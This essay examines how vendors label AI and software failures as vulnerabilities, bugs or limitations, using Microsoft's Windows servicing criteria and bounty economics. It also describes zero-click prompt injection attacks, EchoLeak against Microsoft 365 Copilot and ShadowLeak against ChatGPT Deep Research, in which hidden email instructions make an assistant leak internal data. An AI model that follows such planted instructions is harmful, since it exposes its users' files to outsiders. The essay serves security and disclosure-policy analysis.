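# How incentives shape whether an AI failure is classified as a bug

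## What depends on whether a failure is called a bug

Software companies sort the problems people report to them into categories. The category determines who works on the problem, whether the person who found it gets paid and whether customers hear about it. The categories for conventional software rest on decades of practice. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems have had only a few years to develop theirs, and their products fail in ways that don't fit the older categories well. A chatbot can leak a private document, insult a customer or give instructions for a crime even when all its code works as the programmers intended. The person who labels the failure usually works for the company that made the product.

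Five labels cover most cases:

- A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security property the product is supposed to keep, such as the privacy of one user's files.
- An ordinary bug is a mistake in the product that breaks no security property.
- A limitation is a failure that the vendor (the company behind the product) attributes to how the technology works and does not promise to fix. Vendors also write "by design" or "expected behavior".
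- A content issue is an output that is false, offensive or dangerous. It tends to go to the people who train and filter the model, and the security team may never see it.
- Misuse is a harm that the vendor attributes to what the user did.

One event can often carry several of these labels without anybody lying.

### One email to Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, found a way to steal files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the attack works. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot scans the mailbox in the background, follows those instructions as if they were a request, and extracts sensitive data from internal files. The employee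 doesn't have to click on anything, and can't trace what happened because Copilot also hides where the instructions came from. Aim named the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft.

Microsoft labeled EchoLeak a vulnerability and gave it a CVE, a public identifier that customers and scanning tools use to track a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public database entry, shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on April 9, published it on June 11 and rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim held back its research until the repair was finished. Microsoft then told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers, and that "no customer action is required".

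Other labels were available, at least in principle. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the agency's view that there is "a good chance" such attacks will never be properly fixed. If that is right, Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email is a limitation. Yet Microsoft could still block the route by which the files left the company, and it did. A vendor that wants to avoid the word "vulnerability" can discuss the model's failure to separate instructions from other text without mentioning the leak, which is a separate problem.

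For the same email and the same stolen file, the labels tend to lead to different places:

| Label | Repair | Payment to the finder | CVE and warning | If a customer loses data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Ranked by severity, often with a deadline | A bounty, if the program covers it | Often both | The vendor has acknowledged a security flaw |
| Ordinary bug | When the product team gets to it | Usually none | None | The vendor admits a defect but no breach of security |
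| Limitation | No promise | Usually none | A line in the documentation, perhaps | The vendor can say that it warned everybody |
| Content issue | More training or a new filter | Usually none | None | The argument is about what the model wrote |
| Misuse | None, though the vendor may close an account | None | None | The blame lies with a user |

Vendors depart from this pattern often enough that the departures are informative. Misuse is the worst fit for EchoLeak because the employee did nothing, though a vendor could still blame the customer's administrator for giving Copilot access to so many files. The last column matters most to anyone who wants compensation. A customer with a published CVE record and a severity score is in a better position to argue about losses than one with a help page that calls the behavior expected, even though a CVE isn't an admission of legal fault.

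### How a report travels from finder to closure

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between people who find flaws in software and the vendors responsible for it. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a standard account of how a flaw is handled. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor or to a coordinator. The vendor validates the report, ranks it against others and develops a repair. A public notice follows, and customers install the repair. With a hosted service such as Copilot, the vendor runs the software on its own machines, so customers have nothing to install. That gives vendors a reasonable argument for skipping the notice, although a customer might still want to check whether anything leaked before the repair.

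Triage is the first assessment of a report, which determines whether it is valid, how severe it is, and who handles it. Most of the labeling happens here. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, described his company's procedure on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). Microsoft starts a clock when the report arrives and tries to reproduce the problem. It rates the severity while engineers are already working on a fix, and any payment comes after that. The rating uses a severity classification that Microsoft staff call the "bug bar", which the company extended to AI systems in 2023. Paverd said that Microsoft looks at what an attack achieves. If it harms other users, the company acts immediately. If it only makes the AI "behave slightly differently", the report may not clear the bar.

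Many vendors hire a platform to run this process for them. HackerOne's *Report States* explains that on its platform, one of the largest, a report starts as "new" and becomes "triaged" once someone has validated it and passed it on for repair. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how staff at that software company first check whether a report is out of scope, a duplicate, merely informative or "a feature". If they accept the report, they calculate a severity score and open an internal ticket with a due date.

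HackerOne adjusts a finder's reputation according to how the vendor closes the report: "resolved" adds 7 points, "informative" adds none, "not applicable" subtracts 5 and "spam" subtracts 10. "Informative" means that the report is correct but requires no action. HackerOne notes that vendors often use it to imply accepted risk, so it can serve as a polite "won't fix", the usual term for closing a report without a planned repair. Node.js' *HackerOne Signal requirement* sets a minimum for a related HackerOne score for people reporting problems in Node.js, a widely used programming platform. Finders below the minimum have to contact the security team through a chat channel, and newcomers get a limited number of submissions.

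A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its published scope, which lists the products and kinds of failure for which it accepts or pays for reports. Some vendors run only a disclosure program, which tells finders where to send a report. It can offer them recognition and some protection from prosecution, but no money (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). A finder may therefore report a valid vulnerability without being entitled to a bounty.

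Only organizations designated as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign CVE identifiers. Large vendors are often the CNA for their own products, as Microsoft was for EchoLeak. The CVE Program's rules govern what happens when a vendor objects to an identifier. Severity is scored separately, from 0 to 10, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the scores correspond to ratings of none, low, medium, high and critical.

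CVSS scores look more exact than they are. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. According to GCVE, the two disagreed on whether the damage spread beyond the flawed component and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. Microsoft gave its own product the more severe score, so vendors don't always play down their flaws. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and surveyed 59 of them again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% changed a severity rating they had given before.

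Much of the trouble in labeling AI failures comes from two terms, prompt injection and jailbreak. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction; EchoLeak is an example. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. The difference affects the label because prompt injection can harm someone who typed nothing, such as the employee with the mailbox. In a jailbreak the user is breaking the rules, so the vendor can more easily call the failure a matter of content or misuse.

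A developer of Promptfoo, a tool that tests AI systems by attacking them, offers a reasonable technical test for the word "vulnerability". The developer, who writes as mldangelo, requires an attack that crosses a security boundary and has a demonstrated impact. A security boundary is a separation between users, programs or data that the vendor undertakes to defend. EchoLeak passes because an outsider's email reached internal files and the researchers got data out. A chatbot that swears at the one person who provoked it does not pass. The test's weakness is that the vendor decides which boundaries it will defend.

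### Who pays for a failure and who could prevent it

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His best example is the cash machine. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's general rule is that problems arise when the party who can protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He illustrates this in *The Threat* with Alice, who guards a system, and Bob, who suffers when it fails.

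European banks counted a disputed withdrawal as the customer's mistake until somebody showed otherwise. That rule alone left customers with the losses. Labels for AI failures can have the same effect. If a leaked file counts as a limitation until the customer proves a vulnerability, the customer bears the loss from a system the vendor controls.

A vendor wants to hear about flaws early, repair the ones that would cost it money and choose when the public finds out. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) presents an economic model in which a bug bounty serves all three purposes for a profit-maximizing vendor. In the model, the vendor pays only for private reports, so ethical hackers find more of the severe flaws before criminals do, and news of a flaw stays inside the company until the repair is ready. Where such a program is feasible, it raises the vendor's expected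 profit, but users may remain uninformed while they are still exposed. The paper also cites earlier research in which public disclosure led vendors to patch faster, so a vendor that keeps a flaw quiet escapes some of the pressure to repair it.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who had access to Google's internal data, report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most submissions lead to no product bug. A triager who reads submissions all day will learn to expect nothing from the next one. Accepting a bad report wastes engineers' time and people notice, while rejecting a good one has little consequence for the triager unless the finder goes public. Pride also plays a part. Some of the volunteer maintainers in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug* (2024) spoke of a "software ego" and of feeling personally attacked by a report. They also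 ranked overstated severity fourth among the difficulties of reviewing reports. A triager at a platform such as HackerOne also has to consider that the vendor is the paying customer.

Independent finders want the classification that earns a bounty. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, surveyed bounty hunters and then interviewed 24 of them. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was among the least important. Scope mattered most when hunters chose between programs, and their biggest complaints were about unresponsive vendors and disputes, including disputes over how bugs were graded. A finder who has put weeks of unpaid work into a report has good reason to describe the worst case, which presumably explains some of the overstated severity that maintainers see.

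A firm that sells protection earns far more from attention than from a bounty. Aim's researchers told Goldman that EchoLeak was more than an ordinary security bug and came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user. Aim was then offering clients interim protection for other agents with the same weakness. It could sell much more protection against a flaw in every company's agents than against one Microsoft had already fixed. That incentive doesn't make the claim false, and the NCSC, which has no such product to sell, says much the same about the technology. Aim also held the story back for five months, despite its marketing value.

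Customers want repairs and warnings, though perhaps less than one would expect, because a warning makes work for them and they may have to tell their own clients. They also have trouble judging what they buy. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only the price of a bad one, so sellers of good cars leave. Labels can have a similar effect. If buyers count CVEs and assume the product with more is worse, vendors who disclose flaws lose business to those who don't.

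### Why a company may want the word "bug"

So far, a vendor seems to have only reasons to avoid calling a failure a bug. The word implies a fault that the vendor should repair, and people can later ask about the repair. If it is a security bug, there may also be a bounty to pay and a public record.

But calling a failure a "bug" can also reassure people, because the word suggests an accident with a limited cause, after which the product is fine again. Microsoft described EchoLeak this way: the company had an issue and updated its products, and customers could carry on. Aim said that agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process", and that only a redesign will fix this in the long run. EchoLeak's CVE has a critical score, but it still fits Microsoft's description better, because a CVE covers one flaw in one product, which can be dealt with and finished, and nobody issues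 one for the way language models work. A vendor may therefore welcome the word "bug" when critics say that its product is unsafe by design or that its managers chose the behavior.

The wording can also fall in between. A few months after EchoLeak, the security company Radware showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak the contents of an inbox. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that OpenAI received the finding through its bug bounty program in June 2025, fixed the flaw by early August and marked it resolved in September. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the report, then talked about "continually improving safeguards" and making models more robust. Such wording describes steady progress and makes it hard to tell that one product had a specific flaw.

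### A simple cost model

Anderson's argument lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose that a vendor has received one valid report and can do three things. It can refuse the report. It can make a quiet fix, which is a repair without a CVE or a public warning. Or it can make a labeled fix: repair the flaw, call it a vulnerability, pay the finder and warn the public. The costs depend on these quantities:

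- p, the chance that somebody exploits the flaw if it stays open
- H, the total harm if they do
- s, the share of that harm that the vendor bears
- f, the cost of the repair
- r, the bounty
- a, the cost of a public warning, including bad press
- n, the number of similar reports that become payable once the vendor has accepted this one
- qD, the expected cost of withholding the label: the chance q that the vendor gets caught, times the damage D if it does

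The following numbers are invented. Let p = 0.1, H = $5 million, f = $100,000, r = $5,000, a = $20,000 and n = 50.

| Choice | Cost to the vendor | If s = 0.1 | If s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | p·s·H + qD | $50,000 + qD | $150,000 + qD |
| Quiet fix | f + qD | $100,000 + qD | $100,000 + qD |
| Labeled fix | f + r + a + n·r | $375,000 | $375,000 |

If we ignore qD, a vendor that bears a tenth of the harm refuses the report, because p·s·H is then $50,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. A vendor that bears three tenths fixes the problem quietly. The decision changes where p·s·H equals f, which is at s = 0.2 with these numbers.

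Once a repair is worth making, the vendor labels the flaw a bug only if qD exceeds r + a + n·r, or $275,000. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the damage would have to exceed $2.75 million. The vendor's share of the harm, s, is not part of that condition, so a law that made the vendor pay for all of the harm (s = 1) would get the flaw repaired without changing the cost of the label.

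Precedent accounts for $250,000 of the $275,000 threshold, because of the fifty similar reports. Without them the threshold falls to $25,000, while a bounty of $10,000 would raise it to $530,000. Fifty is an invented number, but the concern about similar reports is real. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the attack a variant of ones already seen in a dozen different products. That October, Microsoft published another command-injection flaw, this time in Copilot for Word (GCVE, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). There is also some evidence that finders respond to rewards. After Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, Wang and colleagues counted about 37% more bugs a month. They could not firmly attribute the rise in the total to the rewards, but the evidence was stronger for the most valuable bugs.

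A vendor may owe far fewer bounties than it fears. Bounty programs pay only the first finder, and HackerOne lets a vendor close several reports as duplicates when one repair resolves them all. If fifty reports share one cause, the vendor may owe one bounty. The duplicate rule is hard to apply to prompt injection because people can argue at length about whether two attacks have the same cause.

The model's largest omission is probably the goodwill that a vendor gains from candor. Security staff at large customers may trust a supplier that publishes its flaws, and finders may bring their next discovery to a company that treated them well. If that goodwill outweighs the harm the label does to the vendor, a selfish vendor will label everything. The model also treats q as fixed, but the finder can influence it. Aim was going to publish, so Microsoft could hardly have kept EchoLeak quiet, and with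 q close to 1 the label seems to do little extra harm. Refusing a report can also raise q, because a finder who has been turned away has little reason to stay silent.

The model of Gal-Or and colleagues also omits the work of reading reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) adds a cost for this work, and this cost rises in proportion to the effort finders put into searching. The paper acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption. But if a label attracts many finders, the vendor pays to read every report they send, valid or not, and that alone can be a sensible reason for a program to exclude a whole class of failure.

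Finally, a vendor may have to pay f more than once. An ordinary coding error can be repaired once. But if the NCSC is right about prompt injection, somebody will find a new route each time the vendor blocks one, so the vendor will pay f again every few months. A company in that position could sincerely call the problem a limitation.

### Four signs of bias

Nobody outside a company sees why it chose a label, and a single decision rarely proves anything. The four patterns below are more suspicious than others, but each also has an innocent explanation that needs ruling out.

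Different vendors may label the same flaw differently. If two assistants follow instructions in the same hostile email and only one vendor reports a vulnerability, money could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that one assistant can open files and send data out while the other can only write a summary, and then the labels should differ. Some disagreement between companies is also to be expected, since many people in the CVSS study disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

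A vendor may pay the finder or repair the flaw while denying that it was a vulnerability. To an outsider, the quiet fix in the cost model would look like this. But engineers also strengthen things that were never broken, and a small payment can be a thank-you. mldangelo endorses a list of repairs to a chatbot as good practice but rejects the word "vulnerability" for most of what they repair. The larger the payment and the faster the repair, the more reason there is to suspect that the vendor privately considers the flaw a vulnerability.

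Sometimes the label changes after publicity, although no new technical fact has emerged. In the model's terms, q has jumped to 1 and the vendor has recalculated. A more mundane explanation is that a tired triager made a mistake, and the news story led someone senior to read the report properly. Telling these explanations apart requires the original report. If the finder's first message already contained the demonstration that later persuaded the company, error and bias both remain possible. If the decisive evidence arrived later, the company changed the label because of that evidence.

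A vendor may also set the scope of its program according to who bears the loss, paying for reports of failures that would hurt the vendor and excluding those that would hurt others. Consistent with this, Piao and colleagues found that AI companies whose policies address these failures usually accept reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies the vendor's model, and seldom accept reports of hallucination, in which the model states falsehoods to the user. But the same companies also tend to accept reports of unauthorized access to data, which may harm customers more than the vendor. A vendor might also exclude hallucinations regardless of who bears the loss, because they cross no security boundary, have no patch and would generate thousands of reports.

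## Windows: which flaws Microsoft promises to patch

When a vendor chooses which security boundaries to defend, it also decides in advance which vulnerability reports it will refuse. The Security Servicing Criteria for Windows, which Microsoft first issued on September 10, 2018, lists the boundaries the company commits to defending, some that it doesn't, and the conditions for a patch.

### Two questions about every report

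The Microsoft Security Response Center checks whether a reported flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to warrant a fix. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for supported versions of Windows, "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, Microsoft may fix the flaw in a later version but, barring exceptions, does not patch it for current users. That amounts to treating the flaw as a limitation, though Microsoft still calls it a "vulnerability".

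Microsoft names ten security boundaries and promises to repair flaws in them. For example, one keeps each user out of other users' data, and another stops a website from reaching the rest of the computer. Microsoft also promises to repair flaws in nine security features, such as the disk encryption system BitLocker. By default, Microsoft doesn't count anything outside its list of boundaries as a boundary.

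Microsoft uses its bug bar to rate the severity of Windows flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. A flaw that lets a worm spread across a network unaided is critical, and one that lets an ordinary user become an administrator is important. A flaw that lets a Word document crash the whole machine is moderate, and one that lets a picture crash only the photo viewer is low. If an attacker can combine a flaw with by-design behavior to do something worse, Microsoft rates the flaw by the worse result. The servicing criteria don't state which rating is high enough for a patch, so someone who reports a moderate flaw can't be sure Microsoft will patch it.

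### User Account Control and the administrator

User Account Control (UAC) is the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program changes the whole system. Microsoft says its goal is to prevent unwanted system-wide changes "without administrator consent". A program that makes such changes without asking defeats that goal, but Microsoft does not promise to patch the flaw that allows this or to pay a bounty for reporting it.

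Microsoft doesn't promise to patch UAC bypasses because it counts UAC among sixteen "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but can't stop them completely. Microsoft argues that bypassing one of these features poses no direct risk, because the attacker must also have broken a real boundary or tricked the user. This argument is weaker for UAC than for the others, because a user who has been tricked into running a hostile program needs the UAC prompt.

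There is an engineering explanation too. According to the summary of Russinovich's *Windows Security Boundaries*, a Microsoft talk that covered UAC, boundaries are harder to define than they look because of compatibility with existing applications and the user's experience. An airtight UAC would presumably break old programs or interrupt people much more often. By 2018 the policy was familiar enough that Weston (2018), a Microsoft security manager, showed a slide in *Hardening with Hardware* with a blank to fill in before the words "is not a security boundary".

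The other well-known exclusion concerns the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program and device. Microsoft promises to keep ordinary users' programs out of the main Windows kernel, but not administrators' programs. It reasons that administrators already control the machine and can turn off security features or uninstall updates. In the bug bar, Microsoft writes that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition", though they may still be reliability issues, so a flaw that might otherwise have counted as a vulnerability is classified as an ordinary bug.

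An attacker who crosses this line into the kernel can disrupt security software and hide the signs of an infection, according to *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* (Vojtěšek, 2024), a report for the antivirus company Avast. Yet Vojtěšek defends Microsoft's position. Drivers are the small programs that connect Windows to hardware, and an administrator can install an old one with a known security flaw and enter the kernel through it. Researchers at the security company Carbon Black found 34 vulnerabilities across more than 200 signed drivers. As long as administrators can enter the kernel this way, Vojtěšek argues, calling the line a boundary would only give users a false sense of security.

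| What the attacker defeats | Does Microsoft promise a patch? | Microsoft's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of an ordinary user's program from the kernel | Yes, if severe enough | A named boundary |
| Separation of an administrator from the main kernel | No | Administrators already control the device |
| Windows Defender Application Control, which restricts what code may run | Yes, if severe enough, but not if the attack needs administrator rights | A feature meant to be robust |
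| AppLocker, which also restricts which programs may run | No | Defense in depth |
| User Account Control | No | Defense in depth |
| Shielded Virtual Machines, which protect a customer's data from a hostile administrator | No | They depend on lines that Microsoft doesn't defend |

Microsoft's bounty programs cover many of the defense-in-depth features, so it pays for some reports of flaws that it doesn't promise to patch. That is one of the signs of bias described earlier, but the innocent explanation is fairly good here. Microsoft keeps improving these features from release to release, and its engineers learn from the reports what to improve.

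### The AppLocker driver

Avast discovered that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, was entering the kernel through a previously unknown flaw in appid.sys, an AppLocker driver that comes with Windows. Avast sent Microsoft a working demonstration in August 2023, and Microsoft patched the flaw (CVE-2024-21338) in February 2024.

Microsoft patched the flaw after Lazarus had exploited it. On paper, the flaw broke one of Microsoft's named boundaries, because it let a non-administrative program reach the kernel. The driver accepted the dangerous request from "local service", a built-in account with fewer rights than an administrator. It refused the request from administrators, so Lazarus, which already had administrator rights on the machines it attacked, had to impersonate local service first. In practice, the attack seems to have crossed a line that Microsoft doesn't defend. Vojtěšek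 concluded that the flaw "may only barely meet" the criteria and that Microsoft was right to patch it.

Outsiders can only infer Microsoft's reasoning. It rated the flaw as requiring low privileges, and Vojtěšek suspects that the local service account was the reason. If so, Microsoft was following its own rule. The attacks may also have mattered, since they showed that someone would exploit the flaw. A third possible reason is that this patch was more useful than most. When an outside company repairs its driver, attackers can bring the old version with them, as Lazarus had done in earlier campaigns. That is harder with a driver that is part of Windows, because the update replaces it.

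Microsoft's warning to customers was less satisfactory than its repair. After the patch came out, HITB's *Lazarus hackers exploited Windows zero-day to gain Kernel privileges* reported that Microsoft had not marked the flaw as exploited. Microsoft later described the flaw as a zero-day, meaning that attackers had used it before a patch existed. That information could have helped customers decide how urgently to install the February updates.

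### The quarrel over publication

A finder whose report Microsoft refuses can still publish it. Security researchers fought over that right long before the servicing criteria existed.

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws reported them privately to the vendor or, from 1988, to CERT/CC, which published the details only once a fix was available. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) writes in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT/CC waited for the fix, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers or ran smear campaigns against them. Frustrated finders turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq and sometimes with code that carried out the attack.

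Part of this fight was about how vendors labeled flaws. Schneier wrote that a vendor could deny a flaw was real if the researcher published only a vague description, and could call it theoretical if the researcher explained the science but released no code. He accused Microsoft of doing both. He also cited Intel, which dismissed an attack on its video encryption system as "theoretical" after the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. A vendor could no longer call a flaw theoretical once there was a working demonstration.

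In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Five computer worms had spread around the world in the previous year, and Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that every one exploited a flaw for which somebody had published such instructions. Some of the worms even reused the published code and file names. Culp argued that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to install a patch, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. Publication had not frightened people into protecting themselves either, since some patches had been available for as much as a year before the worms struck.

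Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). At the time, Gartner was advising companies to abandon Microsoft's web server because of its security record. Schneier thought Microsoft's motive was obvious, because suppressing news of a flaw is easier than fixing it. But he was also tired of security firms that published flaws to sell their own products.

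Culp and Schneier agreed more than their rhetoric suggests. Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor, help while it prepared the patch, and then publish what the flaw did and how to protect against it. Schneier also favored advance notice and called the distribution of easy-to-use attack tools irresponsible. They disagreed mainly over who controlled the publication date. Schneier wanted the finder to announce that they would publish in a few weeks and then do so, whereas Culp set no limit on how long the vendor could take.

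Microsoft announced a coalition that November to put Culp's ideas into practice. The University of Fribourg's *2001/11/15 : Schneier published his monthly newsletter* identifies it as the Organization for Internet Safety. The industry eventually settled on a compromise between the two positions. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible, with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Under this approach, the finder and the vendor try to agree on a publication date, though many finders now set their own deadlines.

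This arrangement works poorly when the vendor refuses a report, because there is no patch to wait for. Publishing the flaw shows attackers a hole that the vendor has no plans to close, while staying quiet leaves users believing that they are protected.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested Schneier's claim about vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how disclosure changed the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched at any given moment. If that chance stays constant over time, disclosure cuts an average wait of 100 days to about 40.

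Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and they responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. Finders don't publish flaws at random, so their choices may explain some of the difference. Still, an effect this large is hard to reconcile with Culp's view that publication brings no benefit.

The effect on customers looks different. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarizes a later analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. The analysis found that publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies. It seems to concern the companies that install patches, while Arora and colleagues studied the vendors that write them. The findings can both be true, because publication embarrasses the vendor but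 doesn't reduce the number of updates a customer's overworked administrator has to install.

### Wrong labels when no money is at stake

People also mislabel reports when they have nothing to gain from it, and anyone who suspects a vendor of bias needs to know how often. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, spent 725 hours examining 7,401 reports that developers had closed as fixed in five open-source Java projects. One researcher read every report and compared its category with the work the developers had done. A second independently rechecked the 3,093 whose category looked wrong, and the two settled their 340 disagreements.

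They found that 42.6% of all the reports had the wrong category. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else:

| What the "bug" turned out to be | Share of reports filed as bugs |
|---|---|
| A real bug | 66.2% |
| An improvement to something that already worked | 9.0% |
| A gap or mistake in the documentation | 5.1% |
| A request for a new feature | 3.9% |
| A reorganization of the code | 2.8% |
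| Other work, such as tests and cleanup | 13.0% |

The opposite mistake was rare. Only 2.8% of the feature requests and 2.3% of the improvement requests were really bugs.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are mislabeled because the person who files the report picks the category, and users tend to regard any problem as a bug. Many tracking systems also select "bug" by default, and developers have little reason to correct the entry after solving the problem. The available categories matter too: in the two projects whose tracking system offered few alternatives, 57% and 60% of the feature requests had the wrong label, against 9% or less in the other three.

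A high rate of wrong labels is not evidence of bias by itself, because about two labels in five were wrong even when no bounty or lawsuit depended on the answer. The direction of the errors is more useful. People in these projects used "bug" too freely, so if a vendor mostly made the opposite error, calling real bugs features or limitations, that would need a different explanation. The explanation might still be innocent, since the vendor's staff choose the final label and know the design better than users do.

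This baseline has a large gap, however, because Herzig and colleagues looked only at reports that developers had fixed. It therefore doesn't show how often developers wrongly refuse a report. They also studied general software work, in which security flaws are a small part. Their developers did the requested work however the report was labeled, whereas at Microsoft the classification determines whether current users get a patch.

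### For and against a written boundary

Written criteria make refusals predictable. In a blog post quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft said it wanted to set expectations about which flaws it would service. A researcher who reads the list before starting won't spend weeks on a UAC bypass that nobody will pay for, and customers learn that they shouldn't rely on AppLocker alone. Anyone can also compare a decision with the rule, as Vojtěšek did with the AppLocker driver, which is impossible when the vendor decides each case in private.

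The other argument for the policy is that engineers who spend a month fixing a UAC bypass can't spend it fixing a flaw that lets a worm into every server. Patches also burden customers. Schneier, a critic of Microsoft's policy, complained in 2001 that administrators received too many patches, many of them sloppy and poorly tested. And if Microsoft promised to defend the kernel against administrators, it would become responsible for holes in thousands of drivers that other companies wrote.

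The objection is that Microsoft pays for the repairs and also decides which security boundaries count. It rates the severity of each flaw and reserves the right to address or not address any report according to its own view of the risk. The default favors Microsoft, much as the rule on disputed withdrawals favored British banks, because Microsoft doesn't have to fix flaws that cross a boundary it hasn't named.

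One exclusion can also lead to others. Microsoft offers Shielded Virtual Machines to protect a customer's data against malicious administrators, but the feature relies on the boundary between administrator and kernel. Because Microsoft doesn't promise to defend that boundary, it doesn't promise to patch the feature either. A customer who bought it for that protection might reasonably feel cheated. The bug bar has a category for "security assurances", meaning protections that Microsoft's communications have led customers to rely on, but Microsoft rates such failures as only moderate.

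Microsoft has both narrowed and widened its criteria, so the changes don't suggest that it simply shrinks its obligations whenever it can. It added the administrator-to-kernel exclusion in January 2019 and another for a group of administrators a year later. In October 2024 it added boundaries around the Secure Kernel, a separate and better isolated part of Windows, and around the protected programs that depend on it. The exclusion for administrators now applies only to the main kernel. Microsoft seems to promise more where it has built something it can defend, which supports the technical explanation for the kernel. UAC is a harder case because, although the technical difficulty is real, Microsoft still shows the prompt to users who have probably never read the criteria.

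## What AI companies' reporting rules accept and exclude

Most AI companies have no equivalent of Microsoft's criteria for Windows. Their reporting rules, if they have any, don't mention AI. Piao and colleagues read the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors to find out which failures the companies accept and how they justify excluding the rest. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have published enough of their rules for outsiders to compare how each company would treat the same failure.

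### How 264 vendors treat AI reports

Piao and colleagues chose their vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, in nine AI categories such as model providers and coding assistants. To find each vendor's policy, they searched the large bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, where websites publish their security contacts. For 96 vendors, or 36%, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40% run a bug bounty, 16% have a disclosure program that pays nothing, and the remaining 8% offer little more than an email address.

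The researchers then searched the 168 policies for terms from AI security glossaries. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the whole sample, mention AI failures. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded each by theme, such as an accepted failure or a reason for excluding one. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the two then coded the rest.

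The policies mention these failures most often, or treat them most differently:

| Failure | Mentions that accept it | Mentions that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning, or tampering with what a model learns from | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

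The sample is so small that if two more vendors accepted jailbreaks, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 45%. The order of the rows is more reliable than any percentage, and the contrast between data access and hallucination is too large for the small sample to explain.

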